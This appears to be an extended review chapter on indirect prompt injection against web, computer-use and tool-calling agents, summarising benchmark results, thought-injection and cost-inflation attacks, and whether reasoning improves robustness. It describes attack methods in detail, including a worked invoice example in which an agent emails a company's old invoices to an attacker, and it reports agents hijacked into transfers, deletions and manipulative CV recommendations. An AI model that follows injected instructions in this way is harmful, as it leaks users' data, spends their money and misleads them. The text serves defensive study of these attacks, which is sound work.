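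Han and colleagues then let SeeAct continue to the end of the task on 13 public websites. They swapped in the altered picture inside their own browser, so no site hosted it. In 87% of runs, the agent chose the attacker's item and completed the purchase, booking or choice of provider. Most of the other runs failed because of pages that did not load, pop-ups and login screens.

WebMirage shows that a computed picture can work on live, changing pages, but not that AgentHijack's commands would work equally well there. In WebMirage, the user asked to buy something, and the agent bought the right kind of item from the wrong seller. The agent only had to change one choice and then carry on as usual, whereas running a terminal command takes at least two actions that may have nothing to do with the user's request.

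### A click, an arrival or a completed act

Researchers measure attacks up to different points, partly because they study different harms and partly because checking one reply is much easier than running a whole computer. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, whose benchmark is AdaptiveVPI, separate three stages. Diversion means the agent reaches the attacker's page, engagement means it interacts with the page, and compromise means it completes the harmful act, such as typing into a fake login form.

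A click can fall at either end of this scale. If the button opens a login page, the agent still has to type the password. If it downloads a malicious file, the click may be all the attacker needs. The studies' headline figures therefore need to be read with their definitions:

| Study | What counts as success | Rate | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yu and Yang | A click on the pop-up, per step | 86% | Commercial |
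| *MIRAGE* | The attacker's next action, on a stored screenshot | 70% to 97% | Open |
| Han and colleagues | A click that the browser carries out | 92% | Open |
| Han and colleagues | A completed purchase, booking or choice | 87% | Open |
| Liu and colleagues | A harmful change to the computer | 20% | Open |
| Cao and colleagues | A completed harmful task, computer use | 0% to 51% | Commercial |
| Cao and colleagues | A completed harmful task, browser | 17% to 100% | Mostly commercial |

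The gap between the pop-up study and AgentHijack in the table doesn't necessarily mean that agents became much safer, because the two measured different things, as the second column shows. A click that led nowhere would have counted in the pop-up study but not in AgentHijack. Another 2026 paper named *MIRAGE*, on phone agents, also measures only a single action on a single screenshot, so its results belong with the early measures.

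The figures from AgentHijack and VPI-Bench are more comparable, since both count only completed harmful acts, but the agents finished very different shares of the attacks they started. In AgentHijack, 43% of the attacks that reached a parsed action went on to change the computer. In VPI-Bench, GPT-5 completed between 84% and 96% of the attacks it attempted, depending on the service. Small models often fail because they make mistakes carrying out the attack, so a more capable agent that is just as easy to mislead will do more of what the attacker wants.

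### Small open models and commercial agents

All the results for computed pictures come from attacks on open models, most with fewer than 15 billion parameters, by attackers who had the weights. The pop-up study tested only commercial models, and so did VPI-Bench, except for Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies.

Success with a computed picture on an open model is weak evidence that the attack would work on commercial agents. When Han and colleagues tried their pictures on other models, the attack worked 81% to 94% of the time on closely related ones, such as a later version of the original model, but only 5% to 24% of the time on unrelated open models. The pictures made the attacker's command more likely on every unrelated model, but usually not by enough to change the model's click.

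Chen and colleagues found even less transfer with document images. They computed patterns on three small open models at once, with no limit on how much the image could change. The patterns never produced the attacker's tool call or extracted private data from any of the three commercial models. They also failed on Qwen3-VL-32B, even though one of the three small models was a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. Transfer within a family may have worked for WebMirage but not here because WebMirage needed only a few exact tokens, while a tool call needs many.

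The most effective type of attack also differs between models, so a developer who relied on tests with small open models would prepare for the wrong attack. A computed picture easily beat written instructions on the small models in MIRAGE. On the commercial models that Chen and colleagues tested, adaptive written instructions worked far better than patterns from other models.

Results for written instructions may not carry over either, even from one commercial model to another. Chen and colleagues based their plain-language instructions on VPI-Bench's examples, but the instructions rarely worked on newer commercial models. The change of model may not be the only reason, because the task also changed from operating a web page to answering a question about a document.

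Results from commercial models are also a poor guide to small models, because small models may accept an instruction they can't carry out. Cao and colleagues tested UI-TARS-7B, an open model built for operating computers, on two of their services. It attempted 79% of the attacks on Amazon and 70% on Messenger, but completed none. In one run, it wrote that it would check its notes for the user's bank account number, then kept opening messages without looking for any notes. AgentHijack found the same pattern in the model's next version.

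## How an injected instruction becomes a series of actions

A more capable agent than UI-TARS-7B can turn one injected instruction into a search, a file and an email without further help, using the same planning ability that makes it useful to the clerk.

### Thought, action, observation

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the loop that most agents now use in some form. The model writes a thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, and then chooses an action, such as a search. The software carries out the action and returns the result, called an observation, and the model writes its next thought.

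An agent's thoughts change nothing outside the model, but the model reads them in the same sequence as its observations. An attacker's sentence in a search result therefore appears alongside the agent's own plans.

Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a large Google model, one to six worked examples of each kind of task. In its written thoughts, the model split goals into parts, picked useful facts out of results, tracked progress and changed the plan when something went wrong. It beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points in a text-based household game and by 10 in a simulated online shop. A person could redirect the agent in the middle of a task by editing its thoughts, and so could an attacker who got text into them.

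Early agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. Yao and colleagues looked at 50 failed attempts to answer questions that needed facts from several Wikipedia articles. Faulty reasoning, including repeating the same thought and action, caused 47% of the failures, and searches that found nothing useful caused another 23%. Today's reasoning models handle such problems much better. They often notice an error and return to the last correct step, which researchers call backtracking.

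### One line on the invoice

Suppose the supplier's invoice has a line of small print saying that the supplier's auditors need copies of last year's invoices, followed by an email address. The clerk has asked the assistant only to check the invoice and pay it. If the assistant accepts the line as part of the job, its run might go like this:

1. It searches the inbox for the supplier's name and last year's dates, and finds nothing.
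2. It reasons that the supplier may have traded under another name, looks through the purchase orders and finds the old name.
3. It searches again and gets 31 messages.
4. It opens the attachments, sets aside the delivery notes and keeps 12 invoices.
5. It emails the invoices to the address. The mail server rejects the message as too large, so the assistant sends two smaller ones.
6. It pays the current invoice and tells the clerk that everything matched.

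The attacker supplied only a goal and an address, without knowing where the company keeps its invoices, which tools the assistant has or the supplier's former name. In AgentHijack, by contrast, the computed picture had to make the model produce one exact command, and a wrong character could have ruined that command.

An assistant that couldn't fill in missing details would also be of little use to the clerk, because "Check this and pay it" doesn't specify which purchase order to look up or which account to pay from.

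Agents can assemble an attacker's goal from separate pieces. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) split each goal into two fragments, neither of which was a complete instruction. They placed the fragments in long outside content, with a cue to combine them, and had a language model revise the wording based on what the target agent did. The average success rate across seven models working with email, GitHub or Slack was 61%, compared with 33% for a similar search that kept the instruction whole.

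This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because only the fragments came with filler, about 8,000 tokens of it. Lee and colleagues could run the target agent repeatedly and watch its tool calls, which an outsider usually can't do with a company's own assistant. But the attack also worked when the two fragments arrived in separate tool results, so a filter that checks one result at a time might never receive a complete instruction.

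### How errors multiply

Leaving the work to the agent has a cost for the attacker, because the agent can fail at any step. Let $h$ be the chance that the agent accepts the injected goal and $p$ the chance that it gets any one step right. If the steps are independent and the agent needs all $n$ of them, then

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) = h \times p^n$$

If an agent has already accepted the goal, so that $h$ is 1, and gets each step right 80% of the time, it finishes a five-step task 33% of the time. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 90% of the time. The gap is wider over 20 steps, where the first agent finishes about 1% of the time and the second 67%.

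Recovering from errors helps in the same way. If the 80% agent notices every failed step and retries it once, its chance of completing each step rises to 96%, and its chance of finishing five steps rises from 33% to 82%. The accounts assistant did this when it searched again under the supplier's old name.

A developer can therefore make a model harder to mislead and still end up with more successful attacks. Suppose an agent accepts 60% of injected goals and gets each of five steps right 80% of the time. Attacks on it succeed about 20% of the time. If its successor accepts only 30% of injected goals but gets each step right 98% of the time, attacks succeed about 27% of the time.

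The steps in a real attack are neither independent nor equally hard, so the formula is only a rough guide. It is most useful for interpreting tests that count started and finished attacks separately.

### Starting an attack and finishing it

In *WASP*, Evtimov and colleagues (2025) tested web agents on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. They planted instructions in posts and project discussions, where any site member could have written them. The 21 attacker goals included deleting the user's project, changing the account's email address and adding an access key. They combined each goal with two user tasks and two ways of presenting the instruction, which gave 84 test cases. A language model judged whether the agent had switched from the user's task to the attacker's, and a program checked whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal.

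The attacks diverted OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, in 86% of cases, but o1 achieved the attacker's goal in only 17%. It therefore finished about a fifth of the attacks it started, which matches the formula's result for five steps that each have a 72% chance of success. The attacks diverted Claude Sonnet 3.7, with reasoning turned on, in 54% of cases, and it achieved the attacker's goal in 4%.

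Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". They reviewed GPT-4o's runs by hand and found that it often followed the injected instruction at first, then clicked on something irrelevant or returned to the user's task. The agents also did poorly on a set of ordinary tasks on the same two sites, where o1 finished 21% and GPT-4o at most 19%.

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones et al., 2025) tested computer-use agents that had access to a whole machine as well as to websites. The user asked for help with a job on the computer, such as installing a program, and the agent had to find the instructions in a forum, a chat or a shared file. The attacker had mixed harmful steps into those instructions. The study paired each of nine user tasks with each of 24 attacker goals and tested four variants of each pair, for a total of 864 cases. Most tests began on the page with the injection, because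 an agent that couldn't find the page would otherwise look resistant. Each case was run three times, and an attack counted as successful if it worked at least once.

GPT-4o attempted 92% of the attacks and completed 66%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's computer-use software, the figures were 64% and 43%.

Attacks that took fewer steps succeeded far more often. GPT-4o completed at least 90% of the attacks that tampered with the system, such as deleting a folder, on all three platforms. Many of these took a single command. To steal data, the agent had to open a file, copy its contents and post them somewhere. GPT-4o attempted at least 73% of the thefts on every platform, but completed none through the forum or the shared files and 30% through the chat, where sending something is easy.

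Liao and colleagues then took 50 cases and started the agents at the beginning of the task, so that they had to find their own way to the injection. They also added newer agents. Reading through the runs by hand, they recorded why each attack failed. The results for four Claude models were:

| Model | Attack succeeded | Never reached the injection | Started but didn't finish | Ignored or recognised the injection |
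|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 25 of 50 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| Opus 4 | 24 of 50 | 11 | 6 | 9 |
| Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Sonnet 3.7 got lost or failed partway in 22 cases. Opus 4.5 did so in only three and finished 38 of the 39 attacks it started, for an overall success rate of 83%. Opus 4.6 never failed for lack of skill, as it recognised the injection in half of the cases and completed the attack in the other half.

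These rates are higher than a random set of cases would give, because Liao and colleagues chose the 50 that had worked best on earlier agents. That choice should have favoured attacks on the older models, so the higher rate for Opus 4.5 is more striking.

Incompetence offers leading commercial agents very little protection against short attacks, and probably less than it once did against long ones. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the thefts that GPT-4o failed to complete are far shorter than that. Neither benchmark includes an attack that takes a day, so there is no direct measurement for attacks of that length. Small open models still fail often, which offers some protection but also makes them poor assistants.

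Recognising the attack protected Opus 4.6, but this protection may not extend to other attacks. The injections in RedTeamCUA all opened with text stressing their importance, a common pattern in published attacks, so less familiar wording could succeed more often.

### Actions already in the plan

An agent usually writes a thought between reading an injected instruction and acting on it. *Breaking ReAct Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) found that once an action is in that thought, the agent seldom reconsiders it. The paper draws on the foot-in-the-door effect from psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request more readily agree to a larger one.

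An attack can be more likely to succeed when a harmless request, such as a simple sum, comes before the harmful one. In the invoice example, the small print might contain a request to look up today's exchange rate, followed by a request for last year's invoices. In a test of 510 existing attacks, each designed to trigger one harmful action such as a money transfer, adding a harmless request first raised the average success rate across four models from 42% to 76%. The rate for GPT-4o mini, which had been the most resistant, rose from 9% to 54%. The test used a language model to simulate the tools.

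The harmless request helped much less when the agent had no tool for it, with an average success rate of 47%. Putting the harmless request before the harmful one, instead of after it, raised the success rate by about 13 percentage points.

Nakash and colleagues then wrote a thought for the agent, saying that it needed to do what the attacker wanted. An outsider can't normally write into an agent's reasoning, so this tested the mechanism. The attack succeeded 88% of the time on average without the harmless request and 97% with it. When the inserted thought mentioned only the harmless request, the agent still went on to the harmful one 93% of the time. In some runs where the agent wrote its own thoughts, it expressed doubts but still carried out the harmful action.

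To add the missing second look, Nakash and colleagues had another model judge whether each thought was safe to act on. This cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4o mini from 66% to 2% when the first request was a sum. The judge also flagged 16% of 1,000 harmless thoughts as unsafe. Telling the agent to reflect on its own plans made little difference, and on one model slightly more attacks succeeded.

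The comparison with human psychology may not be needed to explain these results. A language model continues the sequence it has, and after the first item on a planted list, the second is a likely continuation. The four models predate most reasoning models, which write much longer thoughts and have more chances to change course, so the rates could be quite different for reasoning models.

### How early the agent meets the text

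An injected instruction does nothing if the agent finishes its work before reading it. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, measured this with 20 office tasks by planting an instruction in one of the first five tool results. An agent running on GPT-4o mini followed 60% of the instructions in the first result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third and none in the fourth or fifth.

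These figures don't show that agents become more careful as they work, because the agent had usually stopped before it got to the instruction. When the text was planted in the second result or later, the agent never reached it in at least 13 of 20 runs. Each task needed only three tool calls, so the agent had no reason to look at a fourth or fifth result.

Among the runs that reached the text, the agent obeyed it in 12 of 18 when it was in the first result, 4 of 7 in the second and 2 of 7 in the third. That may be a real decline, but with only seven runs each for the second and third results, it could also be chance. Success rates also ranged from 25% to 75% across four phrasings of the instruction, but with only 20 runs each, those differences may be real or chance.

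Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the instructions at any position. It resisted some of them, but it also called fewer tools and so read less of the planted text.

Rashidi points out that cleaning only the first tool result would have stopped 12 of the 18 successful attacks. This makes sense for an agent that makes three calls and stops. An agent that works for a day may read hundreds of results, so the first is only a tiny part of what an attacker could use.

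### Text that resembles the model's own reasoning

Nakash and colleagues had to write directly into the agent's reasoning. In thought injection, an attacker seeks a similar effect from outside by planting text that looks like the model's own chain of thought. If it works, the model treats the attacker's conclusion as one it has already reached.

Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I Think, Therefore I Attack* on two large models with freely available weights, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2. They asked an agent on an isolated network to summarise a business document that contained the injection. One attacker goal was to open a connection through which another machine could read secret files. The other was to add a backdoor (a hidden way in) to a software project and upload the altered code.

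They wrote each injection in three styles: the target model's own reasoning, the other model's reasoning, and an ordinary request of the kind a user might make. They also tried each one with and without marks that label text as reasoning. Fifty runs of every combination came to 1,200 in total, and an attack counted only if the agent achieved the whole goal. With the marks, the success rates were:

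| Style of the injection | MiniMax-M2.5, connection | MiniMax-M2.5, backdoor | GLM-5.2, connection | GLM-5.2, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own reasoning | 42% | 50% | 16% | 0% |
| Other model's reasoning | 20% | 14% | 0% | 2% |
| Ordinary request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the marks, the ordinary request also failed every time. The two models differed greatly, and GLM-5.2 resisted nearly everything except an imitation of its own reasoning.

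Style clearly mattered, as Ye and colleagues had found in gpt-oss-20b. But here the marks mattered too. Without them, the two highest rates on MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 42% and 50% to 8% and 10%. Models may differ in how much they rely on style and the marks.

Illendula and colleagues point out that their imitations contained each model's plan as well as its style, because they were based on what the model had written when working on the same goal. A ready-made plan could raise the success rate on its own by leaving the agent less to work out. Separating the two effects would require testing the same plan in different styles. The ordinary request also presented the task as a security exercise, which would look out of place in a business document.

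An attacker also has to know which model the victim uses and what its reasoning looks like. Anyone can run an open model and read its reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic don't show users the raw reasoning of their models, so that reasoning is harder to imitate.

### Puzzles that run up the bill

Some attackers may only want to make an agent think more. Providers charge for every token of reasoning, even when they hide it from the user. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted puzzles in material that reasoning models read while answering a user's question. These puzzles are injected instructions because they give the model a task the user never set. The user still gets a normal answer but waits longer for it, and the company that runs the assistant pays more.

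Three early reasoning models wrote an average of about 21,000 tokens on a Sudoku but only 8,900 on harder problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models keep going when a problem has many small steps that they can check, because each failed check leads to more backtracking. Most of their tests used problems that involve calculating the value of a series of choices, and they searched for versions that made models write even more.

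The largest increase was 46-fold, but this figure depends heavily on how little reasoning the original question needed. The table gives o1's average number of reasoning tokens on three sets of questions:

| Questions | Without the puzzle | With the puzzle | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times |
| Factual questions about web pages (FreshQA) | 570 | 7,150 | 13 times |
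| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 times |

The puzzle added roughly the same amount of work each time, between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens. o1's answers remained about as accurate as before.

Coding agents also wrote more reasoning when Kumar and colleagues planted puzzles in their skill files, which are reusable instructions for an agent. OpenCode wrote 12.7 times as much, Codex about four times as much, and Claude Code about three times as much. All three still produced programs that passed their tests. Adding distracting details to images had a smaller effect, with increases of 1.5 to 2.7 times.

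Newer models did not resist the attack better. Claude Fable 5 wrote 3,900 tokens of reasoning under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At the $50 per million tokens that Kumar and colleagues give for Fable 5, those 3,900 tokens cost about 20 cents. That is a small amount for one question, but a puzzle on a popular page could affect a great many questions.

Three detectors that screen a model's input failed to flag the puzzles, which contain nothing obviously harmful. Having a model reword the outside text worked better. It eliminated the extra reasoning caused by a general-purpose puzzle, but a puzzle written to fit the page still raised reasoning to 1.5 times the normal amount. The answers also became less accurate.

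Follow-ups include *CODE* (2026), which prolongs the model's reasoning by planting contradictions in retrieved documents, and *ReasoningBomb* (2026), which studies prompts that make models reason at extreme length. When Kumar and colleagues tried that attack on o1, it increased reasoning by only 12%, but they were comparing it with their own method in a setting that suited theirs.

### Results that cost money at every step

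An attacker can also run up costs by making the loop longer. Agent software often sends the whole sequence back to the model at every step, and the provider charges for all of it each time. A long tool result from the second step therefore costs money again at every later step.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, describe the growth with a simple formula. If the first prompt has $P$ tokens and each tool result adds $T$, then $N$ calls to the model process this many input tokens:

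$$NP + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T$$

With a 2,000-token prompt and 5,000 tokens per result, a model processes 990,000 tokens over 20 calls and almost 4 million over 40.

In the main scenario, the attacker controls the replies of a remote service that the agent already uses, such as a document library. The service returns a plausible page padded with extra text, along with a request to fetch the next page. Unlike a theft, which one wrong step can stop, this attack doesn't require the agent to finish anything. A confused agent that keeps trying still adds to the bill.

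Zhang, Xia and colleagues ran 243 sessions on six families of models. In the worst session, the model processed 14,293 times as many input tokens as in its first call. A short first prompt can make that ratio very large, so dollar costs are easier to interpret. At list prices, the most expensive attack cost $3.40, while no harmless session cost more than 2.5 cents.

They also reran sessions with different ways of handling old results. Keeping the results in full raised the average cost of a session by 21% to 36%. When the software deleted them, agents finished only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. When it shortened them instead, agents finished 10 with one provider and 11 with another.

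A spending limit would stop a session whatever the tool results contained, but few developers seem to build one in. Zhang, Xia and colleagues audited 95 public repositories of code that connects agents to tools. They found that only 17 had any relevant safeguard, and only one of those limited cost.

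## Whether reasoning makes an agent harder to hijack

The accounts assistant writes a chain of thought before it acts on an invoice, and this reasoning could protect the company or help an attacker. If the small print contains a request for last year's invoices, the assistant can reason that the request came from the supplier's document and that the clerk asked only for a payment. It can also decide that auditors often need old invoices and the clerk would want to help, and then work out where to find them.

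In the formula for a multi-step attack, $h \times p^n$, reasoning could lower $h$, the chance that the agent accepts the injected goal, while raising $p$, the chance that it gets each step right. Suppose reasoning raises $p$ from 80% to 95%. To cancel this out, $h$ would have to fall by about a sixth in a one-step attack and by more than half in a five-step attack. Reasoning could therefore protect an agent against short attacks and still make long ones more likely to succeed.

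### More reasoning, fewer successful attacks

In January 2025, OpenAI published the first substantial evidence that reasoning helps protect models against attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering. They did not train the models against the attacks, and in the text tests they added no special warnings.

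One test closely resembled indirect prompt injection. The model received a factual question and a web page that contained both the answer and several injected instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". The attack succeeded more often when the page had more injections and less often when the model reasoned for longer. In most settings, the success rate fell to zero once the model reasoned for long enough. The rate also approached zero when the model received a series of search results with the injections in the last one.

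This test was easy for the model because the attacker's word had nothing to do with the question and the attacker could change only the number of injections. Zaremba and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks on arithmetic problems. They told the model to ignore everything between two marks and let the attacker write anything there. In one version, a second language model revised the attack up to 25 times. In another, the attacker used the model's weights to compute lists of numbers that replaced words in its input. More reasoning helped the model resist in nearly all of these tests, although the attacker still succeeded by using enough computed numbers.

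In some cases, a little reasoning helped the attacker. When the attacker wanted the right answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed if the model barely reasoned, apparently because it couldn't work out what the attacker wanted. The success rate rose as the model reasoned more, then fell towards zero with further reasoning. A model may therefore need some reasoning to carry out an attack and more to recognise it.

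More reasoning also helped little when the rules were unclear. In tests with harmful requests, the attacking model often found wording that removed the obvious bad intent, and even people disagreed about whether the answers broke a rule. These tests used jailbreaks, but injections can be ambiguous too. A line on the invoice saying that the supplier has changed banks could be true, and the assistant cannot find out by thinking for longer.

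Human testers who wrote new jailbreaks for o1-preview still succeeded when the model reasoned more, but they needed more attempts, an average of 22.6 at the highest level of reasoning compared with 11 at the lowest.

An attacker can also try to stop the model from reasoning, which Zaremba and colleagues call the "Think Less" attack. They found a prompt that did this and combined it with 64 examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. The attack worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can watch for it by checking whether the model writes unusually little reasoning.

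Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a model to respond safely: it must separate the parts of its input, have rules for what to do when they conflict, know those rules, and apply them to unfamiliar cases. Their results concern only the fourth. Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests that models often fail to meet the first. A model that mistakes injected text for text from a trusted source may reason carefully and still do what the attacker wants.

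### Open models and exposed reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues repeated the experiment in July 2025 on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning limits ranging from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the limit, the software ended its reasoning and made it answer. If the model stopped early, the software added "Wait" to make it continue.

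One study tested resistance to prompt injection using tasks that each contained a main instruction, some text to work on, and an unrelated instruction inside that text. QwQ-32B ignored the unrelated instruction about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% of the time with 16,000. Most of the other models also improved with more reasoning.

Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the prompt, which explicitly told the models not to follow other instructions in the text. Longer reasoning gave a model more opportunity to recognise and apply that rule. The result is encouraging for developers who state such a rule, but it provides little evidence about models that have none. Even with the longest reasoning, QwQ-32B followed about a quarter of the injected instructions.

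The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning instead of the final answer. They counted an attempt as a failure if the unwanted text appeared anywhere in the reasoning, even if the model left it out of its answer. By this measure, R1-Qwen-14B resisted about 90% of injections with 100 tokens of reasoning and less than 20% with 16,000.

Part of the explanation is that longer reasoning gives an attacker more chances to succeed, just as repeated attempts do. If each token has a 0.01% chance of introducing something the attacker wants, the chance that it appears at least once is 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. Further reasoning can't lower this chance, because anything the model has already written counts, even if the model later rejects it.

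Wu and colleagues point out that this matters less for most prompt injections, because the attacker usually wants to change what the model finally does. It matters much more if the attacker wants a secret and can read the reasoning. For example, if an assistant's system prompt contains a password, the model could repeat the password while reasoning about why it mustn't reveal it.

Hiding the reasoning does not fully solve this problem. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least 10 times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. An attacker could also use the revealed reasoning as a template for thought injection.

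Some models also call tools in the middle of their reasoning. If the accounts assistant sends an email at that point, later reasoning can't undo it. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could write tool calls in their reasoning. The share of injections that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The tools weren't real, so this shows how the problem could arise but gives little idea of how common it is in commercial agents.

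### Reasoning about a picture the model misreads

Zaremba and colleagues also tested a version of o1 with vision on images. The model had to name the object in each picture, and some pictures contained perturbations optimised against Google's Bard. The images contained no injected instructions, and the attack succeeded if the model named the wrong object.

More reasoning lowered the attack success rate only slightly, from 46% to 39%, in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025). Some of this drop may have come from a general gain in accuracy, since reasoning also helped o1 name the objects in unaltered pictures.

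McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only when the model's training lets it understand the altered image well enough to follow its instructions. They tested this with three versions of LLaVA, which had little or no, moderate, or heavy training on altered images. They gave each model a photograph of baseball players with an insulting sentence written on it, and the attacker computed a perturbation to make the model repeat the sentence. In half the tests, they prompted the model to describe only the parts of the image that weren't text.

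This rule made the attack much harder on the heavily trained model and made almost no difference on the moderately trained one. On the model with little or no such training, the attack succeeded sooner with the rule than without it. Each test had only two runs, and the experiment changed the prompt, not the amount of reasoning.

A second experiment tested the effect of reasoning directly, using a vision-language model built from InternVL 3.5 and gpt-oss-20b. Longer reasoning gave the original model little protection against altered images, but it helped significantly after McDonald and colleagues retrained only the vision encoder on such images. In one example, the model had to identify a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning and answered correctly, while the original mentioned it four times, concluded that there wasn't one,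 and answered incorrectly.

Reasoning may not help against computed patterns, because they distort what the model sees. Instructions in small print on an invoice are a different problem, because the assistant can read them accurately and only has to decide whether to obey.

### Comparing different models

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compares reasoning models with similar models that don't reason, using one pair from each of the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families. Most of its 35 tests were attacks by the user. The average attack success rate was 42.51% against the reasoning models and 45.53% against the others.

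The differences between types of attack were much larger:

| Attack | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search for a jailbreak | 63% | 31% |
| Odd string added to the end of a request | 30% | 8% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 42% | 38% |
| Control codes that can disrupt a terminal | 53% | 49% |
| Prompt injection | 58% | 67% |
| Requests for malware | 66% | 84% |
| Code that would run in a victim's browser | 4% | 33% |

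The overall average gives more weight to types with more tests, and 17 of the 35 tests were role-play jailbreaks. If the seven types counted equally, the order would reverse, and the reasoning models would average about 45% and the others 44%. The three-point advantage is therefore weak evidence that reasoning helps in general.

Results also varied between model families. The automated search succeeded 82% of the time against DeepSeek's reasoning model and 4% against its non-reasoning model, but in the Llama family the reasoning model was safer. For prompt injection, the Qwen and Llama reasoning models were each 14 percentage points safer than their non-reasoning counterparts, while the two DeepSeek models were about equal.

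The models in each pair also differed in ways other than reasoning. In the Llama family, Krishna and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta with a 49-billion-parameter one from Nvidia. The Qwen model without reasoning was specialized for code. Any of these differences could have affected how easy the models were to hijack.

Wirth's recruiting study is a closer match to indirect prompt injection, but it is very small. Wirth ran three experiments on two versions of one model, Qwen 3 30B, using three invented CVs. He describes the study as qualitative and doesn't estimate how often its results would recur.

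With no injection, both the standard and reasoning versions chose the best candidate, who had a doctorate in computational linguistics. Wirth then hid a short instruction in the supermarket cashier's CV to recommend him and criticise the others. The standard version invented experience with Python and other tools, which a recruiter could disprove by reading the CV. The reasoning version planned how to make him look good and argued that, as a native German speaker, he would fit in well at an office in Mannheim. Because this argument used a fact, a recruiter would find the manipulation harder to spot.

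In the third experiment, the injection also told the model to present specific weaknesses as strengths, for example by describing a mediocre degree grade as a rejection of grade inflation. The standard version ignored this instruction. The reasoning version followed it, but also wrote that the candidate's basic database skills were "reframed as" something more impressive, which revealed the attack.

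In both attacks, the reasoning version accepted the injected goal and used its reasoning to carry it out. Reasoning clearly helped the attacker here, but we can't tell from a single model how common this is.

### Replaying the moment of reading

Jia, Liu and colleagues published a more careful comparison, *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, in October 2026. They tested the same models with reasoning on and off, starting from the same point in a task, and ran each case several times.

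The experiment began with recorded runs in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace. The software replayed each run's tool calls until the injected instruction first appeared in the agent's input, a point Jia and colleagues call the exposure state. From there, the agent generated new responses and tool calls until the task ended, and those calls changed the simulated inbox or bank account. The researchers then returned to the same state and repeated this continuation, usually eight times without reasoning and four times with it.

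Models usually choose each token partly at random, so runs from the same state can end differently. Jia and colleagues counted a run as hijacked if the agent made a tool call that changed something and contained the attacker's details, such as an account number. Their count includes some incomplete attacks, for example a transfer to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line.

The aim was to find out how much of the outcome was already settled when the agent read the injection. If the same state always led to the same result, reading settled it. If the result changed from run to run, it depended on what the agent wrote afterwards. Jia and colleagues measure this with the read-time share:

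$$V = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_s[p(s)]}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the chance that a run from state $s$ ends in a hijack, and $\bar{y}$ is its average over all states. The numerator is the variance between states, and the denominator is the total variance in the outcome. $V$ is 1 if the outcome is already determined when the agent reads the input, and 0 if every state has the same chance of a hijack.

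Suppose there are only two states, A and B, and the agent is hijacked in half of all runs. The total variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, but $V$ can take very different values:

| Chance of a hijack from A | Chance of a hijack from B | Variance between states | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, each state is 0.3 away from the average of 0.5, so the variance between states is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The state therefore accounts for 36% of the total variance of 0.25, and the rest arises after the agent has read the injection. The attack success rate is 50% in all three rows, so the rate alone can't distinguish them.

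For Qwen3-8B, $V$ was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it, across 518 exposure states in four simulated environments. The share of states whose outcome varied between runs rose from 7% to 28%. The outcome therefore depended much more on what the model wrote after reading the injection.

The effect of reasoning on the attack success rate differed between models:

| Model and environments | Success, reasoning off | Success, reasoning on | $V$, off | $V$, on |
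|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all four | 42% | 32% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 94% | 69% | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and Slack | 62% | 80% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 6% | 51% | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| SmolLM3-3B, banking and Slack | 13% | 12% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Reasoning made the two Qwen models safer and made Gemini and Nemotron more vulnerable. The fall in $V$ for Gemini could be due to chance, but the rise in its attack success rate was large. Reasoning had almost no effect on SmolLM3, which behaved erratically with or without it. In one run, SmolLM3 wrote that the injected request had nothing to do with its task but still transferred money to the attacker.

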